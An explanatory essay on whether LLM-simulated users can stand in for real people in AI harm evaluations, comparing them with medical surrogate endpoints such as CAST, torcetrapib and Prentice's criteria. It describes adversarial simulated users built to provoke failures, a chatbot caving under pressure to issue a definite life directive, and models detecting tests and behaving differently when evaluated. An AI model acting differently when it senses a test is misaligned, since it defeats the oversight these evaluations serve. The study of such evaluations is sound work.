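# When simulated users can stand in for real people in AI harm evaluations

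## What are simulated users, and what are they meant to replace?

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in conversation with an AI system under test. Developers and outside evaluators use simulated users to see how a chatbot behaves when, for example, someone asks it for medical advice or relies on it for companionship. Social scientists similarly use language models as simulated participants, which answer surveys or take part in experiments in place of human subjects. Both produce automated proxies, which are measurements made without human subjects but used as evidence about people.

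These measurements now accompany the release of major AI systems. Anthropic has assessed all its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, a toolbox in which one language model simulates scenarios for the system under test and another scores the transcripts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card, the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, includes scores from simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. All such scores describe text that a model produced, but regulators and parents want to know about human outcomes: beliefs, decisions, actions or injuries.

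### One evaluation, step by step

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a learner who cannot decide between a design course and a programming course and asks a chatbot to choose. The researchers want to know whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh the two courses against their own interests and priorities.

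The test starts from a written scenario. It includes a persona describing the learner's circumstances (with one version for a teenager and one for an adult), the learner's reason for seeking help, and a hidden instruction to the simulated user to bring about a failure. It also includes what the researchers call anchors, moves the simulated user must make at a set turn, in whatever words fit the conversation. At turn three, for instance, the learner might stress that the enrolment deadline is close. Other evaluators write much less detailed personas. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a comparison of simulation methods, covers personas as brief as "a human user" and "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes".

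The conversation then runs for at most six turns, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the learner's messages and the chatbot under test answering them. Before each message, Claude drafts a short private plan that takes account of the chatbot's last answer and the next anchor. The chatbot receives only the message, after software has changed the capitalization and punctuation to resemble casual typing. These changes made no clear difference to how many failures the test found. Evaluators have had to work at this kind of realism. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental-health evaluation, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely.

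When the conversation ends, a third language model, the LLM judge, scores the transcript. It receives the transcript and a definition of the behaviour, but not the scenario or any indication of whether the behaviour counts as good or bad. It outputs a yes or no with a brief justification. In the course example, the right answer is yes only if the chatbot invited the learner to think the choice through; comparing the two courses for the learner is not enough. Yes is a pass here because the behaviour is desirable, whereas no would be a pass for a harmful behaviour.

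The score is the share of conversations that pass. The researchers collected 48,540 conversations, covering 809 behaviours with three scenarios for each, two age versions and ten chatbots. The chatbots passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour.

The simulated users were instructed to provoke failure, and expert reviewers rated about 71% of a sample of conversations as putting significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot, so the second figure is not the rate at which chatbots avoid harm in ordinary use. The judge also makes mistakes. On four behaviours for which several outside experts rated the same conversations, its verdict matched the majority's in 83.3% of cases. Even with a perfect judge, the score would describe only how chatbots behave, because there was no real learner who could enrol on the wrong course. Archiwaranguprok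 and colleagues say that they measure "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves".

### Why simulate a whole conversation?

Most safety evaluations have used a simpler test, which sends the chatbot one prompt and grades the answer. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that this format misses harms that build up through repeated exchange. They imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and attachments would gradually shift. Small effects can compound, as when a slight bias recurs across many hiring decisions, and some behaviours appear only once a conversation is under way.

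Decent evidence supports that last claim. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user hold 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024. They counted instances of 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings. For nine of the 14, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. This is partly because five replies give a behaviour more chances to appear than one does. Evaluators still have reason to run the longer test, because real users also send more than one message.

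In one ImpactBench transcript, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, for help choosing between a stable but stagnant job and an offer that meant moving away from family and friends. In its first replies, the model gave a framework for comparing them and asked about affordability and career growth. The simulated user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and the model replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged the change, the model conceded that it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing trade-offs. An evaluator who graded only the first or last reply would have seen nothing wrong.

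Six turns cover far less time than the student's several months. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that conversations this short cannot represent slow processes such as growing dependence or the loss of a skill.

Researchers simulate users mostly to save money and time. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes human experiments as costly, slow to scale, and limited by recruitment and fatigue. With Petri, by contrast, a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with what Anthropic calls "only minutes of hands-on effort". The difference matters to a company that updates its chatbot often. OpenAI's August report, for example, compares the new models with versions from May and June, and it would be hard to recruit new volunteers for each version at that pace.

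Simulation also makes tests easier to repeat. Logs of real conversations are more authentic, but no two chatbots in them face the same user with the same problem. A scenario with anchors gives every chatbot roughly the same situation. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the same scenarios repeatedly, pairs of conversations differed in which planned objectives they covered. This happened 6.1% of the time with anchors and 18.9% of the time without.

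The ethical reason for using simulated users is probably the hardest to argue against. Nobody should assign teenagers to a chatbot to find out whether it makes them dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues single out young people's use of AI, and emotional attachment to it, as promising subjects for simulation because studies of real people risk causing the harm they set out to measure. But ruling out those studies also removes the data that would show whether the simulation is right, so evaluators have the strongest motive to simulate in the cases where they can least easily check the results.

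### From a reply to a harm

Suppose the learner were real. The chatbot recommends programming. The learner replies, perhaps with an objection or thanks, and comes to believe that programming is the better choice. The learner enrols, and a year later has dropped out and lost the fees. This chain runs from the system's behaviour through the user's replies, beliefs and actions to the harm, and it can break at any step. For example, a friend may talk the learner out of enrolling. The learner might also have chosen programming anyway, in which case every step would appear to be in place even though the chatbot did not cause the harm.

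This is why Ibrahim and colleagues want evaluators to trace how a model's behavior affects its user, and to directly measure changes in people's beliefs, feelings and actions. An evaluator who finds manipulative language in a reply has not shown that it would sway anyone's decision. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. A manager who trusts a biased recommendation harms the job applicant, and a person who uses a chatbot to plan an attack harms strangers. In the attack example, the link between the chatbot's help and the harm is mostly what that help enables the person to do.

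A simulated user supplies only the replies in this chain, and it has no fees to lose. An evaluator can prompt the simulating model to state, in character, how far the simulated user's opinion has moved, but the answer is only more text. Checking whether a person would have answered the same way requires data from people.

A simulated user can serve two different purposes, drawing out the system's behaviour and providing evidence of the system's effect on a person.

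When evaluators use simulated users to draw out a system's behaviour, the evidence they need depends on the claim. One transcript is enough to show that a system *can* produce a harmful reply. GPT-5.6 Terra told a frustrated user to turn down a job, and it hardly matters whether that user was realistic, provided a real person could have typed something similar. A claim about how *often* the system does this needs much more evidence, because the simulated messages must resemble the mix that real people send. The system must also behave in the test as it would outside it. Anthropic notes that a model can often detect a test from its artificial details, and that researchers then no longer see how it behaves in general.

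Simulated and live results can differ even when both tests examine only the chatbot's messages, not what happens to users. In OpenAI's simulated self-harm conversations, the share of replies that complied with its safety policy was 0.967 for the June version of ChatGPT's model and 0.901 for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. Online testing showed no increase in undesirable replies. Both results may be correct, since OpenAI deliberately built the simulated test around difficult cases. The company said it would investigate the disparity.

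To show an effect on a person, an evaluator has to know all this and also how people respond to the behaviour. This requires a far stronger claim, one about cause and effect in people.

### Trials, treatment effects and surrogate endpoints

The usual way to establish such a claim is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to conditions, such as the old or new version of a chatbot. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in what they received. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome that the condition causes. Learners who were going to choose programming anyway don't distort the comparison, because randomisation puts them in both groups in about equal proportions.

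Ibrahim and colleagues included a trial of this kind in their study of humanlike behaviours. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of the same chatbot, Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed on a five-point scale. The ratings averaged 4 for the first version and 3.25 for the second, an estimated treatment effect of 0.75 points. The researchers had used simulated users to elicit the behaviours, and they used real people to measure the effect. The trial is good evidence that the behaviours they counted change how people see a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because seeing a chatbot as human after one conversation does not itself hurt anyone, and the two versions probably differed more than two ordinary releases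 would.

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that take the place of the outcome that matters, when that outcome is too slow or too rare to wait for. A trial of a heart drug may need years to record enough heart attacks, so researchers may measure cholesterol instead. Sometimes they use a surrogate for ethical reasons, as with simulated users. For example, they judge an anthrax vaccine by antibodies because they cannot expose volunteers to anthrax. The parts of a drug trial correspond roughly to the parts of an AI evaluation as follows.

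| Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Drug | Change to the model, such as a new version or a new safeguard |
| Patient | User |
| Biomarker, such as cholesterol | Simulated result, such as a pass rate |
| Illness or death | Harm to the user or to someone else |

A biomarker can stand in for an illness only if a drug's effect on the biomarker predicts its effect on the illness. A correlation between the biomarker and the illness is not enough. Simulated results have to predict harm in the same way, so an evaluator who compares two versions of a chatbot needs the *difference* between them to carry over from simulated users to people. Lifelike simulated users do not guarantee this, and simulated users who are too polite to both versions might still get the difference right.

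Unlike a surrogate endpoint such as cholesterol, a simulated user replaces the person as well as the measurement. A trial that measures cholesterol uses blood from the patients who may later have heart attacks, so it is still an experiment on people, and it does establish that the drug lowered their cholesterol. A simulated result comes from a conversation in which no user took part. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) applies the theory of surrogate endpoints to A/B tests, the randomised comparisons that companies use to choose between two versions of a product. It concludes that such a test is correct by design when the responses come from humans, but only by assumption when they come from a language model.

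## How have stand-in measures misled medicine?

### Suppressing extra heartbeats

A heart attack can damage both the heart muscle and the electrical system that keeps it in rhythm. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which a lower chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled. Patients often don't feel them. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation. A fibrillating heart pumps almost no blood. Patients with irregular heart rhythms were also more likely to die suddenly. By the mid-1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats and a portable monitor that could show whether a drug was suppressing them. The drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives.

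The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry record, 27 clinical centres began randomising patients in June 1987 and planned to enrol 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient to see who responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

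The drugs had therefore already suppressed the beats in every patient in the comparison, so if they failed to save lives, a failure to do that could not be the reason. The rules for ending the trial early suggest that the planners expected the drugs to help. According to the biostatistician David DeMets in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, the rules included a boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for harm.

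In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, after an average of ten months, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
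|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent, caused most of the extra deaths. The two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal events, including fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks, so researchers who recorded everything except deaths could have judged the drugs safe.

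The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial because its results did not yet look bad. In a second phase, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first 14 days on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 patients who did not take it. The investigators stopped that phase early too.

Doctors usually tell this story as a warning against trusting a plausible mechanism over a trial. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses a different reading from the philosopher Bennett Holman, who thinks the case mainly shows how drug companies' money distorted the evidence. Both readings can be right, because a company has reason to prefer the measurement on which its drug does well. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and review, notes that there had been earlier warnings, with safety data from 1980 and 1985 linking flecainide to new arrhythmias,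 especially in people with heart disease.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from recent heart-attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions. The trial shows that suppressing extra beats predicted survival poorly for these drugs in these patients, but not that flecainide is dangerous for everyone.

### Better cholesterol, more deaths

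Cholesterol travels in the blood in several kinds of particle. People with more of it in high-density lipoprotein (HDL, or "good" cholesterol) have fewer heart attacks, while people with more in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more. Statins lower LDL. MDedge reported that in a trial of 10,001 coronary patients taking the statin atorvastatin, HDL still predicted heart attacks and similar events among those with low LDL. This suggested that adding a drug that raises HDL might help patients more than a statin alone.

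Pfizer's torcetrapib was such a drug. It blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Pfizer tested it in the ILLUMINATE trial, which the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) summarises. The 15,067 patients had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes, and all took atorvastatin. The investigators randomly assigned 7,533 to add torcetrapib and 7,534 to add a placebo.

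After a year, HDL had risen by 34.2 mg/dl in patients taking torcetrapib and by 0.5 mg/dl in the others. LDL had fallen by 21.5 mg/dl with torcetrapib and risen by 0.9 mg/dl without it. The drug was very successful judged by cholesterol alone, but 6.2% of the patients taking it had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.0% of the others. Among patients taking torcetrapib, 1.2% died from any cause, compared with 0.8% of the others. Their death rate was 1.58 times as high (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 1.14 to 2.19).

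The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that a month before the end, the safety board had told Pfizer it saw no reason to stop. Harm of this size is hard to detect even when researchers are counting deaths. At the same death rates, a trial with 500 patients in each group would have about six deaths on the drug and four on placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

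Nobody has established why the patients died. Higher blood pressure is one possible cause, since systolic pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg with torcetrapib and by 0.9 in the other group. But patients whose pressure rose more died less often (0.9% against 1.5%). Another possible cause is aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Aldosterone rose with torcetrapib, and patients whose potassium fell more had a higher death rate. The investigators made both comparisons after seeing the results, so neither can establish the cause.

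There had also been a hint that the improvement in HDL was doing little good. *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis* (Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls, 2007) reports a separate trial that used ultrasound inside the coronary arteries of 1,188 patients. The American College of Cardiology notes that torcetrapib improved cholesterol as expected but had no effect on the progress of the disease in the artery walls.

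### Lower blood sugar

For type 2 diabetes, the usual surrogate is glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. People with higher readings have more cardiovascular events, and the ACCORD trial tested whether bringing the reading close to normal would prevent them. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, randomly assigned 10,251 patients to intensive treatment, with a target below 6.0%, or to standard treatment, with a target between 7.0% and 7.9%.

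The intensive group's median reading fell to 6.4% within a year, against 7.5% in the standard group, but the expected benefit did not clearly follow. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, counted together, affected 352 patients in the intensive group and 371 in the standard group. The hazard ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.04, so a modest benefit remains possible. The intensive group had more deaths from any cause, at 257 against 203 (hazard ratio 1.22, interval 1.01 to 1.46), and the investigators ended intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years.

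This evidence of harm is weaker than CAST's. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and other trials did not repeat the finding. In ADVANCE, which *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares with ACCORD, 11,140 patients reached similar readings (6.4% against 7.0%), and the intensive group had 7% fewer deaths, a difference that could be chance. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a longer follow-up of the ACCORD patients, reports no lasting effect on deaths overall, though the risk of cardiovascular death was still 20% higher among patients who had received intensive treatment.

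Many doctors suspected hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. Severe episodes affected 16.2% of ACCORD's intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group. But according to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, later analyses found other predictors of death, including nerve damage and a high reading at the start of the trial. The cause of the deaths is still unresolved.

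Blood sugar is still a useful measurement. DeMets describes an earlier trial in 1,441 people with diabetes, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, in which tight control of blood sugar reduced visual impairment over an average of six years. Lower blood sugar was a good sign for those patients' eyes, but ACCORD's doctors could not rely on it as a sign that their patients would live longer.

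### How a plausible surrogate fails

Thomas Fleming and DeMets used diagrams to explain such failures in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), and DeMets reprints the diagrams in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. In the best case, the disease affects the patient through the surrogate, and the treatment's entire effect also passes through it. Statisticians have turned this requirement into formal criteria. The diagrams show four ways the requirement can fail.

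The surrogate may not be a cause of the outcome it stands in for. Extra heartbeats could be a sign of a badly scarred heart, and if the scarring is the real danger, suppressing the beats would not remove it. The ultrasound results suggest something similar for HDL, at least when torcetrapib raises it. The corresponding risk with simulated users is that developers train a chatbot to drop a phrase that often appears in harmful conversations, and the pass rate rises even though the phrase did not cause the harm.

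A disease may also have several causal paths, and the treatment may affect only the one that runs through the surrogate. This fits ACCORD's disappointing result for heart attacks and strokes, which also depend on blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that outcomes such as survival often reflect many factors, which reduces the effect a trial can expect from any one treatment. Likewise, an evaluator might find that an updated companion chatbot no longer discourages simulated users from seeing friends, while real users still withdraw from their friends because they spend every evening talking to the chatbot.

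Neither of these failures explains why treatment killed patients. If extra beats were harmless, a drug that only suppressed them would have been useless but safe. Fleming and DeMets's scheme can explain the deaths only if the treatment also acts outside the path the surrogate measures. CAST is the clearest example, because arrhythmia killed 43 patients on drugs that had suppressed their extra beats, although the investigators could not say exactly how. Torcetrapib is a probable example because it affected blood pressure and aldosterone, and ACCORD is a possible one if the excess deaths were real. A new safeguard tested on simulated users could cause similar harm if it raised the pass rate by referring everyone in distress to a helpline, and some real people felt dismissed and stopped asking for help.

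A surrogate can also miss a benefit if the treatment works in a way that doesn't affect the surrogate, or if the measurement is too insensitive. This nearly happened in the diabetes trial where tight blood-sugar control protected patients' sight. Early results for microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, were worse under tight control, and a shorter trial might have led doctors to abandon a treatment that worked. A six-turn simulation could similarly miss the benefit of a chatbot whose advice leads a lonely user to ring a friend the following week.

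In another case from DeMets, the treatment changed how the surrogate related to the outcome. Older women with denser bones tend to have fewer fractures, and sodium fluoride makes bones denser. In a trial of 202 postmenopausal women, it raised spinal bone density by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 163 vertebral fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. The link between density and fractures came from women who had not taken fluoride, which seems to have made bone denser without making it stronger.

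This matters for any prediction learned before a treatment existed, including one made by AI. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It shows that researchers need more than accurate predictions to measure a treatment's benefit by the change in predicted risk from before to after treatment. The treatment must also alter the risk of heart failure in a way that appears in the ECG, and researchers cannot check this from data that lack the eventual outcomes. A model that simulates users raises the same difficulty when it has learned from people's conversations with last year's chatbots.

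### When the stand-in worked

HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood, is the best example of a stand-in measure that proved reliable. Doctors had a good biological reason to trust it, since the virus causes the disease and antiretroviral drugs stop it from multiplying. But they had also had a good biological reason to suppress extra heartbeats. Viral load was accepted because trials measured both it and what happened to patients.

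Researchers from companies, universities and government pooled such trials for a meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in July 1997. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) describes analyses of more than 5,000 patients. Those whose viral load fell more at the start of treatment were less likely to become sicker or die. This was true of patients with high and low initial viral loads, with and without previous HIV treatment, and on different drug combinations.

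The advisers accepted viral load as enough evidence of benefit for full approval. The FDA proposed that companies show viral suppression for at least 48 weeks for full approval, or about 24 weeks for accelerated approval, which is faster and more provisional. The panel's chair, Scott Hammer, called the data "extraordinarily strong", according to Seachrist's report on the meeting for BioWorld, but he still insisted on further studies after approval. At a later meeting of the Forum for Collaborative HIV Research, a speaker said that no other surrogate in drug development had been confirmed so rigorously.

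Even so, viral load is an imperfect predictor. The same difference in viral load between two treatments can go with a larger or smaller difference in how many patients develop AIDS or die. The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, could also mislead. DeMets cites a trial of two drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients who could not tolerate the standard treatment. After two months the CD4 count favoured ddI by 20 cells, yet 100 patients died on ddI and 88 on ddC. The difference in deaths may be due to chance, but the better count brought no visible gain in survival.

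The FDA accepted viral load as evidence that a drug helps, but still wanted separate evidence about harm. Its guidance cites an international standard under which companies should follow 300 to 600 patients for six months at the dose they intend to sell, which gives a reasonable chance of detecting side effects that affect one patient in a hundred. A database of that size would probably have missed torcetrapib's extra deaths. This limits viral load's value as a precedent for AI harm evaluations, because it did not replace direct evidence about harm.

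Blood pressure took longer to win acceptance as a stand-in measure. Doctors argued about it for decades, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010), although studies of about 420,000 people had linked higher pressure to strokes and heart disease. The more persuasive evidence came from comparing drugs that lower it in different ways. Diuretics make the body shed salt and water, beta blockers slow the heart, and calcium channel blockers relax the arteries. In 147 randomised trials, the different classes reduced strokes and coronary events by similar amounts for a given fall in pressure, with a few exceptions. A trial of one drug, however large, could not have ruled out that the drug protected patients in some other way. Drugs that work so differently are unlikely to share such a hidden benefit, so the fall in pressure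 is probably what protects patients.

Lower blood pressure is a sign of benefit across many drugs, but a particular drug may have other effects that a blood-pressure reading would not reveal. Beta blockers, for example, gave extra protection soon after a heart attack. Other effects are harmful. A large trial called ALLHAT compared four classes of drugs as first treatments for high blood pressure, and its investigators dropped the alpha blocker early because patients taking it had about twice the risk of heart failure of those taking a diuretic. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who has shown that simulated users correctly predict how rewording a chatbot's instructions affects people would need new human data before trusting the simulations on a chatbot with long-term memory.

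The reliability of blood pressure as a stand-in also depends on how far it falls and which outcome is being predicted. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, analysed 18 trials that compared treatment with a placebo or no treatment. They estimated that a drug must lower systolic pressure by at least 7.1 mm Hg more than the comparison for doctors to predict confidently that it will prevent strokes. They could not estimate a threshold for deaths from all causes from these trials.

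## What makes a surrogate endpoint valid?

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate as a measurement that lets researchers test whether a treatment affects an outcome by testing whether it affects the measurement. If the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it must have no effect on the outcome, and if it affects the surrogate, it must also affect the outcome. This definition is strict enough to exclude measurements that fail as extra heartbeats did in CAST.

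### Prentice's criteria

Let $Z$ be the treatment (0 for placebo, 1 for the drug), $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, with $T=1$ for a patient who dies. Prentice worked with the timing of deaths. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restate his argument for an outcome that either happens or doesn't, which is easier to follow. It starts from an identity:

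$$P(T=1\mid Z)=\sum_s P(T=1\mid S=s,\,Z)\;P(S=s\mid Z)$$

A group's death rate is the average of the death rates at each level of the surrogate, weighted by the share of patients at that level. A drug can therefore change the death rate by moving patients from one level to another, or by changing the risk of patients who stay at the same level. A researcher who measures only the surrogate can see how patients move between levels but has to assume the death rate at each level.

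Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out Prentice's conditions as four criteria.

| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the surrogate | The treatment changes the surrogate | $P(S\mid Z)\neq P(S)$ |
| Effect on the outcome | The treatment changes the outcome | $P(T\mid Z)\neq P(T)$ |
| Prediction | The surrogate predicts the outcome | $P(T\mid S)\neq P(T)$ |
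| Capture | Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome | $P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$ |

A correlation between surrogate and outcome satisfies only the prediction criterion. Surrogate values differ between patients for many reasons, such as age or the severity of a heart attack, and a drug may change the surrogate without affecting them. The capture criterion is harder to meet. It is the statistical form of unit-level surrogacy, the condition that within a trial the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

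Prentice's example shows how hard the capture criterion is to meet. Some of his colleagues wanted to judge breast-cancer screening by diagnoses of "advanced" cancer, because deaths take years to accumulate. They might define advanced cancer as a tumour at least two centimetres across that has spread to the lymph nodes. To meet the criterion, women without this diagnosis must have the same risk of dying of breast cancer whether or not they had screening, so the definition has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. But the same must be true of women with the diagnosis, which favours a narrower definition, limited to cancers so far along that finding them by screening no longer helps.

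It is also hard to show that a surrogate meets the criterion. Researchers look for a remaining effect of treatment among patients with the same surrogate value and hope to find none. Small trials often find none because they have too few patients to detect one. The criteria also require researchers to show that the treatment affects the outcome, and once they have shown this, they no longer need a surrogate for that drug. A 2024 guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

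Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention meaningfully lowered blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not lower deaths from heart disease as expected. He suggested that the benefits of lowering a risk factor may take a long time to appear, and that lowering it may never fully undo the harm already done.

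### The surrogate paradox

By the identity above, a drug can improve a good predictor of death and still raise the death rate. Suppose that 40% of patients on placebo have arrhythmias. Their risk of death is 10%, and the risk for everyone else is 5%, so the overall death rate is $0.40\times10\%+0.60\times5\%=7\%$. A new drug cuts the share with arrhythmias to 10%, but its toxicity adds 6 percentage points to every patient's risk.

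| | Placebo | Drug, as predicted from arrhythmias | Drug, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmias | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk of death with arrhythmias | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Risk of death without arrhythmias | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Overall death rate | 7% | 5.5% | 11.5% |

The death rate rises to 11.5%, although a researcher who counted only arrhythmias would predict that it falls to 5.5%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still makes outcomes worse.

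Checking the correlation again would not reveal the problem, even among patients taking the drug, because those with arrhythmias still die more often than those without (16% against 11%). The surrogate fails the capture criterion because patients with arrhythmias have a 10% risk of death on placebo and a 16% risk on the drug. Finding that difference requires counting deaths in both the placebo and drug groups.

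Even a much smaller toxic effect could outweigh the benefit. The drug frees 30% of patients from arrhythmias and lowers their risk by 5 percentage points, so it reduces the average risk across all patients by at most 1.5 points. If its toxic effect raises the average risk by more than that, the drug is harmful on balance even though it reduces arrhythmias.

A paradox can also arise without any toxic effect if researchers look only at the surrogate's average. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an artificial trial in which the surrogate has three levels and captures the treatment's whole effect. The treatment moves patients from the middle level towards both extremes, and 56% of patients in each group have the bad outcome. With slightly different numbers, the treatment does harm. Suppose the risk of death is 2% for a low reading, 3% for a medium one and 8% for a high one, and the readings are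 scored 0, 1 and 2. On placebo, 10% of patients have low readings, 60% medium and 30% high, so the average score is 1.20 and the death rate is 4.4%. On the drug, the shares are 35%, 15% and 50%. The average score improves to 1.15, but the death rate rises to 5.15%. An update to a companion chatbot could likewise reduce users' average dependence but increase harm, if it made many users a little less dependent and a minority much more so.

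*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) notes that passing the usual statistical tests, whether they analyse one trial or many, does not fully rule out the surrogate paradox.

### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

Since nobody can prove that a surrogate captures the whole effect, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of it the surrogate captures. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on the outcome, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion of the treatment effect explained is

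$$\text{PE}=1-\frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If adjusting for the surrogate makes the treatment effect vanish, the proportion of the effect explained is 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate when the lower end of the confidence interval for this proportion is above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

One trial tested cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9% of the men on the drug and 8.8% of those on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The drug's effect on the log odds of these events was −0.261, and −0.131 after adjusting for cholesterol at one year, so cholesterol explained an estimated half of the effect. But the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%. The data show that lower cholesterol accounted for some of the benefit, but give almost no indication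 of how much.

The interval is so wide because the proportion has the treatment effect in its denominator, and trials rarely measure that effect precisely. Freedman and colleagues calculated that the effect needs to be at least four times its standard error for a useful estimate of the proportion. In the cholestyramine trial, it was about twice its standard error. Even with an effect eight times its standard error, a trial would have at most a 73% chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least three-quarters of the effect. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers with such strong evidence about the outcome would hardly need a surrogate.

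The "proportion explained" can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it isn't really a proportion. In the arrhythmia example, the drug adds 4.5 points to the death rate overall and 6 points among patients with the same arrhythmia status, so the proportion explained is $1-6/4.5$, or about −0.33. The measure's value also depends on the scale used for the effect. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured as excess odds.

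Buyse and Molenberghs add that the proportion explained mixes two quantities, which they recommend reporting separately. When the surrogate and the outcome are both continuous and on a standard scale, the proportion equals $\rho/\text{RE}$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment, and RE, the relative effect, is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. If both are 0.5, the proportion explained is 1, even though the surrogate only moderately predicts how an individual patient will do.

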